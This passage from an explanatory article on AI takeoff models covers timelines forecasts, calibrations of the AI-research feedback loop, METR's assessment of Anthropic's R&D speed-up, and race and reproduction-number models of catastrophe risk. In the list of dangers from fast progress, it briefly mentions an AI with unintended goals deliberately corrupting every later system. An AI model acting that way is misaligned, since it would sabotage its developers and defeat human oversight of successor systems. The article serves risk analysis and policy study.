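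The first stage still relies on METR's time horizon, which the model uses to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs to do all of a company's coding. With Lifland's inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. The old time horizon method, with its inputs at their medians, gave January 2027 if the doublings sped up and September 2028 if they didn't, so the new date is three to five years later. Of the five-year difference, about two years come from AI having a smaller effect on research before it fully automates coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised inputs account for about a year each. The group reported that its views had changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI.

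In the third stage, whether progress accelerates depends mainly, as in earlier models, on whether better software improves research taste faster than ideas get harder to find. With the median inputs, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of software efficiency, while each doubling needs 2^0.315 times as much research effort to maintain the same growth rate. Dividing 0.248 by 0.315 gives returns of 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last. The simulation behind the scenario implied returns of about 2, which shortens each doubling by about 30 percent. In the new model, 38 percent of runs still accelerate through better taste alone, and others move fast because computing power keeps growing.

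The new model has many more inputs than the old one, and one of the most influential is again a guess about the required time horizon. Lifland thought full coding automation required a time horizon of about 125 years, while Kokotajlo thought three years was enough. One reader found both figures too high, and Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was. The result also depends on how the time horizon grows. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave 2029 for full coding automation, but 2034 if the time horizon grew exponentially at the assumed starting rate.

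METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out much of this because it is meant only to estimate a date for automation. It doesn't separate research taste from coding and deliberately excludes accelerating time horizons. As a result, it can't describe takeoff, since superhuman research taste drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model.

### Dates that move both ways

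The forecasters' own views had also shifted. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do almost everything moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August 2025, and to December 2030 by January 2026.

In April 2026 he shortened his forecasts again, moving his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because he lowered the required time horizon from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months if the horizon doubles every four months. Lowering the requirement would have brought the date closer even if no AI system had improved.

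*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, depends less on this guess. It combines three ways of estimating when AI will do all the coding. One uses coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI. The group is much less uncertain about the uplift that corresponds to full automation than about the corresponding time horizon.

The same update grades the original scenario and finds that reality has been moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90 percent of that pace, one would arrive between mid-2027 and the start of 2028. But this calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same, and the scenario's most dramatic acceleration comes after the superhuman coder. The grade so far is good evidence that the authors anticipated the general pace of progress, but it can't yet show whether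 95 years of research would fit into two months.

### How the qualifications disappear

A median, a most likely year and the date in a story are different things, but people easily confuse them because each is a year. When the December model came out with later dates, some journalists reported that the authors had been confident of 2027 and had now backed down. According to Longterm Wiki, the group published a clarification in January 2026 to correct this. The authors had already added a note to the scenario's website in November, seven months after its release, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

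A claim in a paper of 28 September 2026 could lose its qualifications just as easily. The paper has more than twenty authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It says some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. This describes where certain trends lead if they continue, so an author could sign it while expecting a later date. The Brazilian magazine Exame headlined its report with the paper's warning that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable in the coming years. The headline keeps the "could", but someone who reads only the headline won't learn that the mid-2028 date rests on extrapolations, or that the authors call them tentative.

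The best-known case of simulation output being read as a forecast predates simulations of AI takeoff. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In its standard run, which assumed no major change in how the world economy worked, population and industry grew past what the planet could support and then collapsed before 2100. Other runs assumed more resources, cleaner technology or deliberate limits on growth, and some of them avoided the collapse. The book warned that the graphs showed tendencies and were not exact predictions for any particular year. Critics nevertheless claimed for decades that it had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates came from a table of how long known reserves would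 last if consumption kept growing exponentially. The next column assumed five times the reserves, which raised the figure for gold from 9 years to 29 and for oil from 20 years to 50.

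## Can measurements of today's AI settle the inputs?

Guesses determined most of the results in *AI 2027*, and the later models replaced some of those guesses with others. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to guess as little as possible. They filled in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration with published measurements where they existed, then calculated what the one remaining number would have to be for the condition to hold.

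They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The condition is then a product of three terms:

*returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × response of ECI to efficiency > 1*

The returns to research come from comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, triples every year. The staff of leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have also grown roughly threefold a year. If efficiency and research effort grow equally fast, each doubling of effort goes with one doubling of efficiency, so the returns are 1.

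To estimate the third term, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a line to Epoch AI's data on models' scores and training computation. A model trained with twice as much computation scores about 4.5 points higher, and they assume that algorithms twice as efficient would have the same effect. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the slope in the formula is 4.5 divided by ln 2, or about 6.5.

The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. With returns of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or the growth rate falls. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort. That requires an increase of about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

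To see whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Nobody had then shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. This is below 15 percent, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

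### How firm is the verdict?

At 15 percent per point, 16 points would have to multiply research effort by almost 12, so a fourfold gain is far too small. But each term is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate only the second row below. The other rows apply their formula to estimates of algorithmic progress that they list.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research inputs | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
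|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.6 | 10% |

In the fourth row, the 9 percent gain is enough, which reverses the verdict. The break-even point is about sevenfold growth a year. The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of building a model, whereas the threefold figure covers only pretraining. ECI scores measure finished models, so an estimate for the whole process seems the better match. However, another estimate for the whole process is 3.5-fold, and at that rate the 9 percent gain is not enough.

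The last row restores the original verdict. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on inference for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. (Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.) If inference is a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold over a year, while everything else grew threefold, then research inputs as a whole grew about 4.3-fold. Tenfold progress is less impressive when inputs grow this fast, because more of it comes from extra effort. Input growth of 3.7-fold would be enough to restore the verdict.

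The fourfold productivity gain is also doubtful, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4 percent per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

Even if people do become four times as productive, research as a whole would speed up by less, because it also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With an elasticity of one third, quadrupling the labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3 percent per point. The survey also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is even smaller.

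Together, these variations favour the verdict. It reverses only if algorithmic progress is fast, research inputs grow slowly and we accept a survey result that even the people using it distrust. But the 9 percent gain per point is an average, and the loop's current strength depends on the most recent points. If the first eight points made research only 1.2 times as productive and the next eight produced the rest of the gain, each later point added 15 percent, which is practically at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise in roughly this way, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

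They also describe a way to estimate the gain without relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. A more capable model can often be replaced by more copies of a weaker one. Older measurements of this trade-off suggest that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 percent more copies. If a company spends its money efficiently, the percentage increase in research effort equals the percentage increase in copies multiplied by inference's share of research spending. With a share of 10 percent, an ECI point adds 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. For an ECI point to add 15 percent, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on inference. This is a weak check because the trade-off figures come from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks, but it agrees with the others.

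The response of 6.5 is supposedly the best-measured term. Using it requires treating algorithms and training computation as interchangeable, which is wrong if algorithms help mostly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Also, if the figure comes from a line fitted across models from different years without accounting for release dates, some gains from better algorithms may be counted as gains from computation. That would make 6.5 too high and the threshold too low.

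### What nobody outside the laboratories knows

The most important missing number is the share of research spending that goes to inference, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI shows how quickly it grew, but not whether it is now 1 percent of the budget or 30 percent. They also lack reliable figures for the training computation of models since 2024, for research spending over time, and for the number of researchers as distinct from other staff.

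Some of these figures are in a company's accounts. The gain in research effort is harder to measure because a company would have to run an experiment. Ideally, a laboratory would randomly give some teams better models than others and compare how much research they complete. It could also randomly vary how many researchers and chips each team gets, to find out how easily labour replaces computing power. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

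*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements that companies could make regularly. Several would fill the gaps in the calibration. A breakdown of computing power by activity would show how much goes to inference for research. The share of research spending that goes to computing power rather than salaries could rise as AI replaces labour. A yearly figure for how much less computation a given test result requires would update the estimate of algorithmic progress. Time-tracking software could record whether researchers spend their days writing code, choosing experiments or checking AI output.

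Chan and colleagues also propose comparing teams of people, teams of AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If the AI teams do best, AI has more potential to take over the work, and if the mixed teams do best, people still add something. Skilled participants are expensive, and differences in skill between participants would make the results hard to compare from year to year. None of the 14 measurements directly gives the gain per ECI point, but a company could estimate it by repeating the comparison with two models whose ECI scores it knows.

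Most of the other measurements concern oversight, such as how often AI-generated work contains defects. Chan and colleagues don't expect companies to publish everything. They suggest that governments collect the commercially sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps release only industry totals.

Companies have begun to publish some numbers of this kind. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on staff productivity, the role of AI in development, and the company's ability to intervene in what agents do. OpenAI has reported on productivity, the pace of experiments, and how often agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what measured values would lead it to limit automation.

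### What the laboratories' figures measure

Anthropic published an index of AI's role in its own research in September 2026. As Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

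Anthropic derived these percentages from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for doing this and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

An index like this can't directly replace a term in the formula. Suppose the 26 percent had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time, and Claude now did it instantly. The remaining 74 percent would limit the overall speed-up to 1.35 times. Claude's help with the rest adds to this, but the index doesn't measure how much. It also doesn't show whether the tasks that Claude leads are the ones that hold research back.

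Other Anthropic figures suggest that human attention is one thing holding it back. Business Today reports in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Yet agents spend around 80 percent of a session waiting for a person's instruction, decision or approval. Even an infinitely fast model would shorten such a session by only about a fifth. A more capable model might save more time if it needed less direction.

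The amount of code written can also be a misleading measure of research speed. Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer from this how much faster research had become. He reasoned that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the amount of code only up to a limit, which would be double for engineers who used to spend half their time on other work. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that other work isn't such a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code is less useful than the old. One participant in the discussion explained how the second could happen. When code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas, but it finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa presented his conclusion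 as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its framing, coarse questions and small sample. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

Public benchmarks avoid the problems of self-reporting, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

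### An outside look at Anthropic

METR got access to such evidence between August and October 2026. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, seven weeks after the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

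METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own recent ones. The technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 one because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae explains in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Estimates of the pace of progress based only on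 public models will therefore lag somewhat. Zvi adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow.

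METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the speed-up. It guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling of research effort would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the two models were fewer than 4.5 ECI points apart. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

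Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

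### Does a doubled pace mean the threshold has been passed?

It is tempting to read METR's result as a refutation of the earlier verdict. But a feedback loop below the threshold can also double the pace of progress, as some further arithmetic with the formula shows. Call the product of the three terms the strength of the loop. If the strength is 0.5, every extra percent of capability growth brings back half a percent through better research. That half brings back a quarter, and so on, and

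*1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2*

If human labour, computing power and other outside inputs keep growing as before, progress eventually settles at twice its old pace and never takes off. In general, a loop of strength *s* below 1 multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*). Cunningham and colleagues derived a 9 percent gain per point from the survey, which gives a strength of 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, and would eventually multiply the pace by 2.3. A strength of only 0.47 would multiply it by 1.9.

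So METR's result is close to what a loop below the threshold would produce. But if the loop's strength were above 1, the pace would also pass through 1.9 as it rose, so a single measurement can't distinguish the two cases. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but that doesn't distinguish them either, because "the use of AI" includes running many more agents on many more chips, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds the chips fixed.

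A series of measurements that tracked both input growth and the pace of capability improvement would distinguish them. If the pace levelled off while inputs grew steadily, the loop would appear to be below the threshold. If the pace kept rising without inputs growing any faster, the loop would be getting stronger or already be above the threshold. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away. METR's figure for the current pace doesn't support such a date without an assumption about how the loop's strength will change.

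### When AI does the research

Better data would still leave the Lucas critique, an objection that the economist Robert Lucas made famous in 1976. He argued that a relation measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists thought that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once people came to expect the higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the relation broke down.

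In 2013, Yudkowsky objected to forecasts of an intelligence explosion based on the history of human research, because a relation estimated while people did the research may change when AI does it. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is open to this objection. They combine people, AI systems and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that each kind of effort finds new ideas in the same way. They state this assumption openly, and make it so that they can use data on human researchers to estimate what AI researchers would achieve.

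The amount of duplicated effort could change, for example. Thousands of copies of one AI system could share every result at once, which human researchers can't do, but they might also all have the same idea. Suppose that *λ*, which accounts for duplicated effort, and *β*, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find, have both been 0.6, so that their ratio gives the measured returns of 1. With the same historical data, the gain needed per ECI point would fall from 15 percent to 12 percent if better sharing raised *λ* to 0.8, but rise to 23 percent if the copies thought too much alike and *λ* fell to 0.4.

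Some evidence already hints that the relation does change. In METR's training test, the AI agents levelled off early, which suggests lower returns when AI does the work. Returns may be higher when AI chooses which experiments to run. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers 50 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

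Historical estimates are still useful despite this critique. People who reject them also need some view of the returns to AI research, and they usually base it on the same history. For example, someone who expects AI research to slow down because every other field has slowed down is also extrapolating from human researchers, but without stating numbers.

So far, the change from human to AI research has also been gradual enough to observe. If Anthropic's index is roughly right, AI now leads about a quarter of the company's research, so Anthropic could compare AI-led projects with the rest over the same months and with the same computing power. Each new estimate will draw on a period in which AI did more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call it "arguably the most important empirical exercise" to estimate the loop's strength, track it over time and extrapolate when it might pass 1. Ord's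 argument about early data implies that such an estimate would hold only near the capability levels where it was measured, so it would need frequent updating.

Lucas wanted economists to keep measuring, but also to model the decisions that produce a relation, so that they could work out how it would shift when circumstances changed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest something similar for AI research. A future model could describe which research tasks a laboratory chooses to hand over to its AI models as they improve, and calculate the gain per ECI point from those choices instead of taking it as given.

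## What can these models say about danger, as opposed to speed?

Most takeoff models calculate how capability, algorithmic efficiency or economic output changes over time. None of these quantities is a harm. Efficiency could rise a thousandfold in a year while AI systems did what people wanted, and a much slower rise could end in disaster if they didn't. To get from speed to danger, someone has to add claims about what goes wrong when progress is fast. Ord lists several:

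- People have less time to find and fix faults. If each new model is a much larger step than the last, society can't learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems before very powerful ones arrive.
- Safety research falls behind, because AI speeds up work on capabilities more than it speeds up work on safety.
- The leading developer pulls further ahead of a rival that is a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.
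- Faults pass to successor systems. An AI system with goals its makers didn't intend could deliberately corrupt every later system.

Ord's equations describe only growth, so he argues for these links in words. Other researchers have modelled the race for the lead and the lag in safety research, but the claim that faults are inherited still rests mostly on verbal argument.

None of the links requires an explosion. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further. The shape of the growth curve stays the same, but each year now brings a decade of progress. Suppose people need six months to notice and correct a fault in a new system. In that time, AI would now make five years' worth of progress at the old pace instead of half a year's. A rival three months behind the leader would be two and a half years of progress behind. A takeoff can therefore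 be dangerous even if returns to research are well below 1.

The example assumes that finding and fixing faults takes as long as before. If AI made that work ten times as fast too, the six months would shrink to 18 days, and in that time AI would again make only half a year's progress at the old rate. The danger therefore depends on how fast AI advances compared with how fast faults are found and fixed, and most takeoff models calculate only the speed of AI progress.

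### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to calculate the probability of disaster when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ* (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

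A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. But its AI also becomes slightly more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one. When both teams are at safety level *s*, the gain is 0.01 × *s* and the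 loss is 0.01 × ½, so they stop benefiting from further cuts at *s* = ½.

The race then ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected value is 0.25. If both had chosen full safety, it would have been 0.5. With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s = µ/(e·n)*, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

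| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by cutting safety. But the risk can fall as teams are added when they know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *µ* = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because only weak teams cut safety in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

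Armstrong and colleagues found it more surprising that knowledge of capabilities raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak can take more risk by cutting safety, since it would seldom win otherwise. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a narrow lead cuts safety to protect it. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its closest rival could then catch up only by dropping all precautions.

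All these results depend on the minus sign in *c − s*, which assumes that safety slows a team down. If the score were just *c*, every team would choose full safety, and the risk would be zero whatever the number of teams, their enmity or their knowledge. If safety slowed teams half as much, so that the score was *c − s/2*, the effect would be the same as doubling *µ*, and the risk in the two-team example would fall from 50 percent to zero. The model therefore can't show that precautions slow developers down or that competition makes AI dangerous in practice. It can show less obvious things, such as how information affects the risk if we accept that precautions do slow developers down.

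The model has no feedback loop and no passage of time, so its equations would be the same for a fast or a slow takeoff, although a fast one might justify the assumption that the first AI decides everything. The model also complicates Ord's point about a wider lead, because when capabilities are public, a leader that is far enough ahead can take full safety precautions and still win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, similarly finds that a laggard that isn't very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Faster progress could therefore both concentrate power in one developer and give that developer more room to be careful.

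### When the racers can respond

Later models qualify the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that secrecy makes restraint harder. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, self-interested firms won't race permanently. In between, either racing or restraint can last. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint breaks down more easily, because a firm can build up a lead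 before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can't react to each other. The two models have opposite implications for whether governments should make companies disclose their capabilities.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual work. More firms again make the race more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win. Giving firms more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few firms it can also make the race safer.

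### Danger inside a takeoff

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) combines a race with a takeoff. In the model, AI speeds up capability research, and every month carries some risk of catastrophe. Part of the risk comes from using a system of a given capability, and part from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research cuts the risk at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

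In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories complete takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule for how much computing power to use on capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The rate at which safety knowledge grows also comes from that example, which supposes that a system of safety reviews would lower the risk to about 40 percent. The 4.1 percent follows from these two judgements and Gan's other assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also takes its level of danger as an input, assuming that a country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85 percent of the time.

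Going slower is safer in Gan's model only because safety knowledge accumulates. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, since 1 − *e*^(−1.39) is 0.75. Half of this hazard comes from using systems and half from training stronger ones. If safety knowledge never grew and laboratories spent twice as long at every capability level, the hazard from training would stay at 0.69, but the hazard from use would double to 1.39. The total of 2.08 would raise the risk to 87.5 percent.

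Gan's main example also assumes that AI doesn't speed up safety research, although it makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of takeoff. Gan's equations allow the growth of safety knowledge to depend on capability, but the example keeps that growth constant. So this example, too, assumes the lag Ord warns about.

Even if people agreed on the probability of catastrophe, they could still disagree about how fast to go. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' payoff and leaves out losses to everyone else, which biases it towards speed. But it also leaves out what people would lose by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In its model, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and for many inputs the best plan is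 to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly.

### Slowing progress or weakening the loop

A government that wanted to make takeoff less dangerous could try to slow all AI progress or to weaken the feedback from AI to AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers a way to compare the two. Its model shows how much time each kind of measure would leave, though it does not include harm.

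It centres on a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

*R = gain × closure / hardening*

The gain is how strongly a small rise in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. Closure is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing, review, training and deployment to benefit the next system. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

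Burtsev's capability scale runs from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of current methods. In one of his scenarios, the gain is 3, so a rise in capability of 0.01 could make research about 3 percent more productive. Closure starts at ½, so half of that gets through. Hardening starts at 2, so the same rise makes further progress about 2 percent harder. *R* is therefore 0.75, but it would be 1.5 if all of the gain got through.

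Burtsev notes that his threshold is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, but he adds a delay before an improvement makes research more productive. The delay doesn't affect whether *R* exceeds 1, but it caps the growth rate of improvements at ln(*R*)/delay. With an *R* of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, however many chips and researchers the company has. With a delay of a year, the limit is about twenty months.

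In the simplest version of the model, extra money, staff or chips make AI improve faster but leave *R* unchanged. A cap on computing power would therefore slow progress without weakening the loop. Requiring companies to test AI-generated improvements thoroughly before using them could lower closure or lengthen the delay. Keeping people involved may not lower closure, which can stay high if they review AI's work efficiently. Burtsev acknowledges that effects on speed and on *R* aren't fully separate, since more computing power can also strengthen the feedback or shorten the cycle.

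The two kinds of measure affect timing differently. The first and last rows below come from Burtsev's scenarios, and the middle row from an approximate solution of his equations. He places AGI at 0.5 on the capability scale and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Scenario | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Gain of 6, half the baseline pace | about 16 | about 4.7 |
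| Gain of 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |

Halving the baseline pace delays AGI more than halving the feedback loop's gain does, but halving the gain leaves much more time between AGI and superintelligence. Slowing everything therefore helps safety researchers more if they mainly need more years before AGI, while weakening the loop helps them more if they can find the important faults only by studying human-level systems.

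A regulator who examined each company separately could also miss a loop between companies. Two companies that each have an *R* of 0.7 can cross the threshold together if each contributes improvements worth another 0.4 to the other, as the linked sectors of software and chip design can.

In Burtsev's comparison of research environments, openness shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence from 6.1 years to 2.8. In Gan's model, by contrast, perfect openness slows the race. If every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Burtsev fixes how hard the companies work and tracks how their findings spread, while Gan lets the laboratories choose how hard to work. In the real world, openness could both speed up progress by spreading findings and slow it by giving laboratories less reason to race.

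To use *R*, a regulator would need measurements of the gain, closure, hardening and delay, and of the transfer of improvements between companies. Burtsev knows of no direct estimates of the gain, the hardening or how quickly closure rises, and he chose values that produce different kinds of takeoff. He set the baseline pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, broadly in line with expert surveys. Progress on benchmarks can't replace these measurements, because a company can improve quickly with a low *R* or slowly with a high one.

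The measurements would also have to be precise. If the realised gain and the hardening were each estimated at 1.5, with a possible error of 20 percent, *R* could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5. A regulator would have to repeat the measurements too, because *R* can change over time. In the scenario with a gain of 3, it climbs from 0.75 to about 1.06 and falls below 1 again well before AGI. An *R* of 1 marks a change in how improvements spread, but it is not a safety threshold, since Ord's tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if *R* stayed below 1 throughout.

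### Is such modelling worth doing?

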